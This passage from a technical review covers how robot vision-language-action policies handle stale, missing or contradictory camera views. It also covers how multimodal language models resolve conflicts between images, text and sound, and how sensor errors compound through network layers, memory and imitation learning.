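The benchmark LIBERO-VPro covers a wider range of models. Its creators ran about 196,000 simulated episodes and 200 trials on a real arm. They tested three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) and three world-action models (FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM). These are the percentages of simulated tasks completed when one view was stale or missing and the other was normal:

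| Model | No fault | Outside view stale | Wrist view stale | Outside view missing | Wrist view missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 37.2 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 15.3 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 | 48.8 | 7.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 43.3 | 2.2 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 21.7 | 12.4 | 19.7 | 0.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 40.6 | 1.4 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 0.9 | 35.0 |

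Five of the six models depend more on the wrist camera. LaWAM depends more on the outside camera and fails almost completely without it, so we can't assume which camera will matter most for a new model. On average, the VLAs handled a missing view better than the world-action models did, although LingBot-VA completed 53.8% of its tasks when its own predicted images replaced the camera feed.

For most of these models, a stale wrist view was less harmful than a missing one, the opposite of what Suh and colleagues found. But their frozen image never changed again, while LIBERO-VPro's stale streams include delayed ones, which keep updating. Unlike a frozen image, one that is always half a second late would eventually show the robot on the rail that it had passed its goal.

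*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another benchmark built on the same tasks, includes short freezes, in which the image stops for one eighth of the time a model normally needs for the task. When the freeze was the only fault, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.3% to between 71.3% and 92.9%, depending on when the freeze came. OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to between 32.5% and 55.0%. A brief freeze can therefore be almost harmless, but some models often don't recover from it.

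Whether a policy outputs a distance to move or a target position may also matter. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* groups several temporary faults, including repeated frames, late images, and arm and gripper commands that are out of sync. X-VLA, which outputs target positions, lost 1.4 percentage points under these faults, the smallest loss of the seventeen policies. π0.5 lost 6.7 points. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

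### When two cameras disagree

A stale view creates a contradiction by accident, because one camera shows the past and the other the present. LIBERO-VPro also creates contradictions on purpose, with both images current. π0.5 normally completed 97.2% of these tasks. It completed

- 79.2% when the cameras disagreed about how many objects there were
- 74.3% when they disagreed about an object's condition
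- 56.8% when they disagreed about whether the target existed
- 52.5% when they disagreed about where it was.

The other models showed a similar pattern, and LaWAM fell from 98.5% to 46.3% when the views disagreed about position. Such a disagreement gives the policy two incompatible destinations. The arm can often complete the task despite a disagreement over numbers, because both cameras still show the target in the same place.

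Suh and colleagues tested which camera a policy follows by shifting the target 3 centimetres in one view or both and recording the resulting command without moving the arm. When the gripper was within 6 centimetres of the target, shifting the target in the wrist view alone changed the command from π0.5 (with proprioception) 87% as much as shifting it in both views. Shifting it in the outside view alone changed the command 3% as much. At 24 to 40 centimetres, the figures were 61% for the wrist view and 38% for the outside view. GR00T responded mostly to the wrist view at every distance.

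At long range π0.5's two responses add up to about 100%, as in a weighted average. This looks like the forced fusion of the two rangefinders, with weights that depend on distance. But the conflict is only 3 centimetres, and even an observer who infers whether two signals share a cause would often fuse signals that close together. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy stops averaging when the conflict is large.

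In a related test, one view was ten frames older than the other. π0.5's commands matched the wrist view in 77% of cases early in the episode, but the outside view in 61.5% while the arm was carrying something. This agrees with the earlier result that, after the grasp, a frozen outside camera ruined the attempt but a frozen wrist camera usually didn't.

### Trials on real arms

Suh and colleagues ran 100 trials in which π0.5 controlled a WidowX, a small physical robot arm, to put a block in a bowl. With proprioception, it succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine of ten with the outside camera black, five of ten with the outside camera frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. Without proprioception, it failed every trial in which the outside camera was black or frozen. The camera conditions ranked in the same order as in simulation.

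Blacking out the outside view left 90% of the real robot's successes but only 31% of the simulated ones. The real test had only ten trials, but even allowing for chance, the true rate for this task is probably above 60%. The real task, moving one block, may be easier than the simulated ones. In two of the nine successful trials, the arm also touched something it shouldn't have, which never happened with working cameras.

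Freezing also pushed the real arm's joints towards their limits less consistently than it had in simulation. Suh and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The controller may have prevented it by cutting off large steps and positions near the limits. Another possible cause is that the policy on this arm output target joint positions, and repeating the same target doesn't move an arm past it.

The creators of LIBERO-VPro used a larger arm, a Franka Research 3. These are the numbers of successes in ten trials:

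| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, move an object | LaWAM, pick and place | LaWAM, move an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Outside camera black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target hidden from the outside camera only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside camera delayed | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the outside camera blacked out, the same model succeeded in nine of ten trials on one real arm and one of twenty on the other. Access to proprioception could account for a gap this large, since it made the difference between nine successes and none on the WidowX. The robots, tasks and training also differed, so for now a result from one arm is weak evidence of how often another will fail.

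Delayed images from the outside camera had no effect on π0.5 when it only had to move an object across the table, but most of its attempts to pick up an object and place it failed. Picking and placing has more stages, and each stage depends on the previous one leaving the arm in the right position.

### When a policy succeeds without looking

The last row of that table shows a different problem, since the cameras worked perfectly. The experimenters moved the target a short distance and put another object where the target normally stood. In simulation, this reduced π0.5's success from 97.2% to 22.3%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.0% to 4.3%. Placing an extra object of the target's colour or shape elsewhere lowered π0.5's success by only about five percentage points. The gripper touched only the wrong object much more often when that object was in the target's usual place.

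A policy that repeats the movement it learned for a scene would behave this way, and it would also score well under many visual faults. If the bowl is always in about the same place, hiding it from the camera makes no difference to an arm that would have gone there anyway. High success under a fault can therefore mean either that the policy uses the remaining information well or that it never needed the information it lost.

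Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found direct signs of this in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm picked up the bottle as before. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of its tasks, nearly as many as the 47.8% completed by a model that received them.

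Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rote memory. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from the same university, repeats their observations but adds that they don't prove memorisation. Its own results support this more cautious view. When the target started in a new position, π0.5 still completed an average of 73% of tasks across the four LIBERO suites, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 36%. π0.5 evidently uses the image to find the target, although it can fail badly when something else occupies the target's usual place.

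Policies also don't ignore images in general. *LA4VLA* (2026) measured how clearly a model's movements differed between opposite instructions. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.16 when the image was missing, and to 0.03 when the image belonged to the opposite movement. Black and frozen cameras would also have hardly affected the models if they had only been replaying movements.

Tests that hide objects help show what models use images for. In LIBERO-VPro, most models still succeeded fairly often when a mask covered the target, but covering the gripper did the most harm of the masks around the point of contact. Other experiments found that hiding the target was far more damaging. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports that occlusion cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%, and *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) also describes occlusion by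 other objects as a serious difficulty for VLAs.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the number of cameras. OpenVLA has only the outside view. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested versions of OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera while an object blocked the view of the target. Averaged over the four suites, the version with the wrist camera completed 66% of the tasks and the version without it 2%. The successes here came mostly from a second view of the target, not from a memorised movement. A test that hides the target from one camera can't measure how much a policy relies on memory unless it accounts for what the other camera shows.

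A frozen camera image can sometimes raise a robot's score. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a test in which an obstacle appears in the arm's path while it is carrying an object, with another route still open. π0.5 completed 21.1% of these tasks with live images and 41.3% when the image froze just before the obstacle appeared. The world-action model Cosmos Policy improved from 9.0% to 50.0%. Seeing the unfamiliar obstacle seems to have disrupted both policies, while the frozen image let them carry on as usual. But the score measures only whether the object reached its destination, so an arm that knocked the obstacle aside would still count as a success.

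## Which input does a multimodal language model believe when they conflict?

A multimodal language model combines text with images, sound or video, so a sentence can contradict a photograph. In the basic test, the model receives a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat" and then answers a question.

### What counts as a right answer

When a picture of another animal is captioned "cat", the right answer to "Which animal does the caption name?" is "cat", however clear the picture is. Nobody can mark an answer to "Which animal is this?" without knowing whether the caption or the picture is wrong. That question can show that a model prefers one input, but the preference isn't an error. The most useful reply may be one that points out the contradiction. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a test with conflicting images, sounds and text, therefore records whether the model mentions the disagreement, describes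 each input separately or declines to choose.

The question itself can also conflict with the image. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking what colour the ball is in a picture of a surfing dog. There is no ball, and a good reply points this out. Most of the models they tested were prone to describing things that weren't there.

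An input can also conflict with what the model learned in training. If a caption calls a yellow banana blue and the model answers "yellow", it may have used the picture or recalled that bananas are yellow. To tell which, experimenters need to check what the model answers without the picture or the caption.

### Reporting one input while another contradicts it

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) ran the dog-and-cat test on four 7-billion-parameter models. They took pictures from five standard collections, gave each a wrong caption, and asked the models to report either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Almost every model did worse than when it had only the input it was asked about, and most wrong answers matched the other input. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on captions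 than on pictures. Qwen2.5-VL handled both well in most collections, but on CIFAR-10 it reported 98.3% of captions correctly and only 34.5% of pictures.

A model could fail this test because it doesn't register one of the inputs, doesn't register the contradiction, or registers both but answers from the wrong input. To find out which, Hua and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a network's internal activity. After the early layers, the probes recovered both the picture's label and the caption's with high accuracy. By the final layers, they distinguished contradictory pairs from matching ones almost perfectly. So the models seem to have had the information they needed, although a successful probe doesn't prove that they used it.

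Hua and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that select the answer. A transformer has many attention heads, small units that each control how information moves from one part of the input to another. The researchers multiplied the output of one head at a time by a constant and recorded how the answers changed. Some heads, which they call promotion heads, push the answer toward the picture or toward the caption, regardless of which one the question asks about. Router heads push it toward the input the question asks about. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly when one head's output was multiplied by ten.

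| Pictures | Asked for | Unchanged | Router head × 10 | Image head × 10 | Caption head × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | picture | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Pascal VOC | caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | picture | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |

Amplifying the image head makes the model better at reporting pictures but much worse at reporting captions. Hua and colleagues found the router head using Pascal VOC, and amplifying it improves both kinds of answer on that dataset. It also helps on CIFAR-10, though more than half of the answers about pictures there are still wrong. On a set of bird photographs, it lowered caption accuracy by 4.9 points.

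### When sound and picture disagree

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, ran a similar test with video. Their benchmark, MMA-Bench, has 658 short clips in which a visible object makes the sound. It also has a copy of each clip with the sound of a different event, so that a church bell might appear with the sound of a dog barking. One question asks what the video shows and another asks what the sound is. These are the percentages of correct answers:

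| Model | Picture question, sound matches | Picture question, sound conflicts | Sound question, picture matches | Sound question, picture conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |

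Conflicting sound hardly affected how well Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite named what was in the picture, but the model almost never named the sound correctly when the picture conflicted with it. PandaGPT's accuracy on sounds fell even lower, though it was poor to begin with.

The scores for matching clips also overstate how well the models hear. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sound with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on sound questions rose from 46.6% to 54.4%. The model could evidently name the sound of a church bell by seeing the bell, so a test that uses only matching inputs can't show whether a model heard a sound or inferred it from what it saw.

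A false caption lowered this model's accuracy even more than a conflicting soundtrack or picture did. When one line of text named the wrong thing, accuracy fell to 37.8% on picture questions and 12.0% on sound questions.

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 examples that each combined a sentence, a picture and a sound from different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The model had to choose which of three labels best described what the example was "mainly about", so there was no right answer.

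Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text in only 7%, while Gemini 3 Flash chose the picture in 82%. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text in 52% of cases. Every model chose the sound less than 21% of the time, and Ming-Lite-Omni chose it in only 1% of cases. When Yan and colleagues gave the models only two inputs, every model preferred pictures to text, pictures to sound, and text to sound. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), which tested both input orders, also found that language models with audio input strongly favour text over speech that contradicts it.

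Even these results don't fit a fixed ranking perfectly. When Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni received only a picture and text, they followed the picture more often. When a sound was added, they followed the text slightly more often than the picture, although they rarely followed the sound.

### Evidence that a model can read but doesn't use

People often show by their face or voice that they don't mean what they say. In one clip used in *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a speaker says sarcastically, "there's no place I would rather be than here". The model has to judge whether the speaker's feeling is positive or negative, and the words alone suggest the wrong answer.

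Wang and colleagues studied a small model that combines text, voice and facial features using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on clips with inputs missing at random, so it could also work without text. From the test data, they picked out cases where all three inputs pointed to the correct answer, and conflict cases where the words were misleading but the voice or face was not. They then ran the same model on the conflict cases with the text removed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each of four collections of clips.

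| Collection | Number of conflict cases | Inputs agree | Inputs conflict | Inputs conflict, text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 36 | 94.7 | 22.2 | 63.0 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 20 | 97.8 | 16.7 | 86.7 |
| CH-SIMS | 31 | 89.6 | 38.7 | 68.8 |
| CH-SIMSv2 | 73 | 93.7 | 59.4 | 83.1 |

The model is right in 90–98% of cases where the inputs agree but only 17–59% of cases where they conflict. When one input is removed, it gets 63–87% of the same conflict cases right. So in many of the cases it got wrong, it must have been able to read the voice or face but failed when combining them with the words, a problem that better cameras and microphones wouldn't fix.

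Some of the contrast comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the cases. They counted a case as a conflict only if the text was misleading, so removing the text was likely to help. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, and 63% of 36 cases is not clearly better than that. In the two CMU collections, separate models judged what each input conveyed, and the models for voice and face were weak. CH-SIMSv2 has the most cases and human judgements of each input, so its less dramatic rise from 59.4% to 83.1% is the most convincing result.

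Relying on the text is usually sensible, since removing it would lower the model's accuracy across all non-neutral CMU-MOSI clips from 80.2% to 53.9%. The model seems to have learned how reliable text is on average, but not how to recognise when it is unreliable. People, by contrast, let one sense influence another less when the two signals are unlikely to share a cause.

Wang and colleagues also collected 620 clips with misleading words and tested larger models that had no special training for the task. InternVL3-8B judged 67.7% correctly from muted video, but only 21.6% when it also had the transcript. Adding the transcript lowered the accuracy of two other vision-language models by 47.9 and 53.1 points. In 280 other clips with accurate words but a misleading face, the transcript raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 60.7% to 98.9%.

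A high score on sarcastic clips alone doesn't prove that a model uses tone or expression. If all its answers are reversed, a model that reads only the transcript scores 94.4% on the clips with misleading words but 0.7% on the others. It is therefore important to look at both sets of clips together.

### Does each model have a fixed preference?

The models in these sarcasm tests followed the words, while most of those that Yan and colleagues tested followed the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did both. It chose the picture in most of the three-way conflicts and largely ignored the sound. But in the sarcastic clips, its accuracy fell from 53.9% with the video muted to 28.7% with the sound on, probably because it could then process the misleading words. A spoken sentence may therefore influence a model far more than the sound of a dog barking.

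Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, argue that modality preference is mostly a product of the test. They gave 13 models two written passages that supported different wrong answers to a question, one as ordinary text and one as an image of the text. They used only questions that each model had answered consistently without any passage, so that they knew its own answer as well. From the rates at which a model followed each passage, they calculated

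G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

A model that follows the image on 60% of questions and the text on 20% scores +50. So does one that follows them on 3% and 1%, so G measures the direction of a preference but not how often the model accepts either passage. These are some of the scores:

| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, image first | NQ-Swap, text first |
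|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | +4 | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | +4 | +7 |
| GPT-4o | +4 | −19 | +7 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 | +33 | +30 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 | −47 | +22 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

Changing the order of the two passages reversed the preference of eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. Many of them favoured whichever passage came last. The scores were also generally smaller on NQ-Swap, where the passages differ only in one name, than on ConflictQA, where they are separate pieces of writing.

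Lee and colleagues go a little too far in calling the preference an artefact, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans toward the image in all four columns and LLaVA leans toward the text. Their images contain only writing, so the results aren't direct evidence about photographs. But *Grounding on Request* (2026) found a similar instability with other conflicts between images and text. All three of its models favoured text on one benchmark, while two of them favoured the image on two other benchmarks.

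When only one passage contradicted the model's own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 adopted the passage's answer more often if the passage came as an image, with scores of +43 and +15 on ConflictQA. Most of the open models had scores close to zero.

The way software prepares an image can also change the result. Lee and colleagues processed Qwen2.5-VL's images the way LLaVA's software does, without changing the model. Qwen2.5-VL's score on NQ-Swap with a single passage fell from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. The opposite change barely affected LLaVA. The new processing may have made small print harder for Qwen2.5-VL to read, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

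Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the most recent commercial models in these conflict tests. Their developers have since released stronger models, but comparable results for those don't seem to be available yet.

### Why a little blur can change the answer

The quality of an input also affects how much a model relies on it. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred the images they gave to Qwen3-VL-8B, first without text and then with text that contradicted the image.

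| Blur | Correct from the image alone | With conflicting text, follows the image | With conflicting text, follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| level 1 | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| level 2 | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| level 3 | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

At level 2, the model can still identify most of the images, but it has almost stopped answering from them when the text disagrees. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) measures preference by the log-odds

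s = log [P(text's answer) / P(image's answer)]

where both probabilities are those the model assigns when it has both inputs. The text's answer wins if *s* is above zero.

Suppose a picture makes "dog" six times as likely as "cat", and a caption makes "cat" four times as likely as "dog". If both animals were equally likely beforehand and the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios, giving odds of 6 to 4 for "dog". Then *s* is log(4/6), or −0.41. Now suppose blur halves the picture's ratio from six to three. The picture alone still favors "dog", but the picture and caption together favor "cat" by 4 to 3, so *s* is +0.29.

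So a sharp switch isn't necessarily a flaw, because an ideal observer could show one too. Whether Qwen3-VL switches at the right point depends on how often text is wrong in ordinary use, which this experiment didn't measure. But a test with clear images can overstate how much a model will rely on a dirty camera. Low image quality may also be why Qwen2.5-VL did so badly at reporting CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels across.

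### Steering a model toward one input

Sometimes the user knows which input to trust, as when a doctor wants a diagnosis based on a scan, whatever the patient's notes suggest. Pan and colleagues looked for attention heads that they could use to enforce such a choice. They ran the model with the image alone, copied the output of one head into a run with conflicting inputs, and measured how far this moved the answer toward the image. They did the same with text, and kept the 30 heads with the strongest effect in both directions. Ten examples were enough to find them among more than 1,000 heads.

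Increasing those heads' attention scores for the image and lowering their scores for the text raised the share of answers that followed the image from 47.3% to 79.5%. Steering the other way raised the share that followed the text from 42.2% to 86.8%. Prompting the model to use the image or the text achieved only 61.1% and 64.6%, respectively. Changing 30 random heads had almost no effect, so the choice of heads matters.

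But if we know which input to trust, we can delete the other. On the same benchmark, this gives 85.4% when we keep only the image and 87.9% when we keep only the text, both better than steering. The case for steering is that the inputs usually agree, and then the model does best with both, reaching 94.5%. Pan and colleagues therefore built a version that compares the model's image-only and text-only predictions and steers strongly only if they differ. When conflicts were rare, this version kept most of the benefit of having two inputs, but a person still has to specify which one to trust.

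Steering was much less useful for Lee and colleagues' goal of having a model treat both inputs consistently in either order. On a set of ConflictQA questions, steering Qwen2.5-VL toward text reduced its preference for the image from +78 to +60 when the text came first, but strengthened its preference for text from −39 to −87 when the image came first, because steering toward one input can't remove a preference that reverses with the order. Asking for balance in the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL's preferences but raised GPT-5.4's preference for the image from +2 to +71 when the image came first.

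### Training on contradictory inputs

Chen and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 13,277 videos, most of which had the wrong sound, to answer from the input each question named. When picture and sound conflicted, its accuracy rose from 25.2% to 79.8% on questions about the sound and from 58.7% to 94.4% on questions about the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25.0% on the sound questions.

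The new skill transferred only partly to other conflicts. With a false caption, the trained model answered 91.9% of picture questions correctly but only 28.6% of sound questions. On a separate benchmark, it made fewer mistakes about sounds and objects that weren't there. Although the model had learned to answer from the requested input, it got no better at judging whether a sound and a video matched, scoring 49.6% both before and after training, which is about chance.

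The mixture of training examples also matters. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested a model on conflicts between sound and images where it should have followed the sound. The model did so in 42.8% of cases before further training, 61.3% after training on a complete two-by-two grid of matching and conflicting cases, 45.1% after training on conflicts in only one direction, and 43.8% after training with inputs removed at random. Some versions of the model gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. With those answers excluded, the full grid still did best, at 67.0% compared with 51.1% for random removal.

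Other training methods have had smaller effects. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on conflicting evidence, its preference for the image when the text came first fell from +74 to +52, but its preference for the text when the image came first hardly changed (−69 to −67). Wang and colleagues trained their sentiment model to judge each input separately, and stopped training the combined answer on examples where those judgements disagreed. Accuracy on the 620 clips with misleading words rose from 58.8% to 61.7%, although always answering "negative" would have scored 61.9%. A fairer measure, how often adding the text spoiled an answer that the model had got right from sound and video, fell only from 32.2% to 30.1%.

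Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced invented details more than ordinary training on correct answers did when questions asked about things that weren't in the picture. They rewarded a model for replies that matched the correct one, such as pointing out that there was no ball in the picture when the question asked about one. But reinforcement learning was less stable than ordinary training, and they could use only 1,000 examples because the model's performance collapsed with longer training.

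## How does one bad reading spread through a learned system?

A robot or a car has to keep acting, so a reading that was false for a tenth of a second can still affect what it does much later. A false caption given to a language model, by contrast, may cause only one wrong answer. An error in a sensor reading can grow inside the network that processes it, persist in the agent's memory, move the agent somewhere unfamiliar, or cause errors in other programs that depend on the result.

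### Through the layers of a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can enlarge or shrink an error. The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number C for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. If x is the correct reading and y the false one, the output changes by at most C times the size of the error.

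Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a simple upper bound on how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the network can multiply it by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Actual amplification is usually far smaller than the bound. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of an error and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double an error, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every error unchanged. As *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) explains, the bound is exact only when the directions of greatest stretching line up from one layer to the next.

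Such an alignment rarely arises by chance. If each of ten layers doubles errors along one of 100 directions and leaves the rest unchanged, and those directions are unrelated from layer to layer, a random error typically grows by a factor of only 1.16 (the square root of 1.03¹⁰). An attacker, however, can search for the error that grows most. Some errors also disappear along the way. ReLU, a common activation function, outputs zero for every negative number, so an error that changes its input from −3 to −2 has no further effect.

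In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants in the image classifier ResNet50 was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the greatest sensitivity they measured on a sample of 200,000 photographs. The network's true constant lies between the two, and computing it exactly is impractical for large networks. In a toy problem small enough to check at a million points, the product bound was 389, the sensitivity at the training examples reached 136, and the greatest sensitivity anywhere was about 144. The product remains popular because it is easy to compute, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), but it is of little use for predicting how a trained network will respond to a faulty sensor.

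The toy network was most sensitive to small errors when it was close to switching between two answers, as it would be when a gripper is almost near enough to close.

### Through memory

Many agents keep a running summary of what they have sensed. A very simple one updates its memory *h* with each new reading *x* by the rule

h ← 0.9h + 0.1x

If one reading is 100 too high and all later readings are correct, the bad reading adds an error of 10 to the memory. Each later step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after *k* more steps the memory is still 10 × 0.9ᵏ too high. The error is 3.5 after ten steps and takes 22 steps to fall below 1.

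The errors over all steps add up to 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, the size of the original spike. The memory has spread the error over time without reducing the total. A slower memory, which keeps 99% of its old value at each step, would rise by only 1 but would take 69 steps to lose half of that.

A sensor that stays wrong does more damage. If its readings are 100 too high for 22 steps, the agent's memory ends up 90 too high. After the sensor is repaired and gives 22 correct readings, the memory is still about 9 too high.

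If the rule kept all of its old value, the error would never fade. This happens in a robot that estimates its position by adding up its movements. If it records one movement as 10 centimetres too long, every later estimate is off by 10 centimetres until another sensor corrects it.

The effect of a false reading is harder to predict in a learned memory than in either example. An LSTM uses its current input and previous output to calculate how much of its memory to keep, so a false reading can change how much it forgets as well as what it stores. The network might keep the false value or discard a correct memory that it needed.

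### Through the agent's own actions

Most VLAs keep no record of past images, but the arm's position carries their errors forward, even once the camera is working again.

This is a particular problem for a policy that learned by copying an expert, because it has mostly seen the situations that a competent expert gets into. Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell calculated how much this can cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result, which follows from a short argument:

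1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε.
2. The chance that it has left the expert's path by step *t* is therefore at most tε.
3. In the worst case, it never finds its way back and loses every step from then on. The expected loss at step *t* is then at most tε.
4. Over a task of T steps, the losses add up to at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2, which is no more than T²ε.

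If a policy has a 0.001 chance of error at each step and can't recover from an error, it loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task. If each error affected only its own step, it would lose 0.1. In a 1,000-step task, the averages are 368 steps without recovery and 1 step with isolated errors.

The same arithmetic applies if an occasional sensor glitch causes the wrong action. If the agent doesn't recover, it loses 91 steps to a glitch at step 10 of a 100-step task, but only 11 to a glitch at step 90.

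Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, runs that policy, and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The expert then supplies the right action for each state. DAgger adds these examples to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process.

This changes the bound from T²ε to uTε, plus a constant. The error rate ε is now measured on the states that the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake with a loss of three steps, the main term for the 100-step task is 3 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.3 steps.

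The improvement depends on the agent being able to repair its mistakes. A gripper that is 2 centimetres off course gives a small *u*, but an arm that has knocked a glass off the table may have failed the task. *u* can then be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

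### When longer tasks make errors worse

The quadratic bound holds the per-step error rate ε fixed as the task gets longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this can be too pessimistic. A policy that errs on average once in a thousand steps would disagree at least once with about 10% of 100-step demonstrations and 63% of 1,000-step ones. The same number of demonstrations can therefore rule out smaller error rates when each demonstration is longer.

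Foster and colleagues prove that the reward lost by imitating an expert does not grow with the length of the task, T, if the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step and be trained with the log loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. If every step can earn a full reward, the lost reward grows in proportion to T instead of T². For experts that always act the same way in the same state, querying the expert as DAgger does can't improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

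These results are only partly reassuring about faulty sensors. They assume that the network can represent the expert's behaviour, and they concern errors that more demonstrations can remove. If a loose cable causes a wrong action once in a thousand steps, extra demonstrations made with a good cable won't lower that rate.

Robot arms raise another difficulty because their commands are continuous. A policy can only approximate an expert's movement of 13.72 millimetres, whereas it can exactly match a choice between "left" and "right". *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, one millimetre becomes 117 millimetres after 50 steps.

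The result from Simchowitz and colleagues holds even for systems in which disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one its policy will control. A correction that stabilises one system destabilises the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but it would not be imitating the expert. When they simulated a system of this kind, sending random commands or none produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

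The theorem covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time, with no randomness or the same amount everywhere. Policies that output chunks of actions fall outside it, and in the simulation chunks slowed the growth of error. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that chunks, or noise added to the expert's actions during data collection, can limit compounding errors without repeatedly querying the expert. But with a faulty sensor, a chunk also prolongs the effect of one bad image.

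In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how fast errors grow in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by slightly changing a single action and comparing the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. When the simulator replayed the expert's remaining actions, the median growth rate over 24 steps was equivalent to multiplying the error by about 1.2 when moving a can and 1.9 when hanging up a tool.

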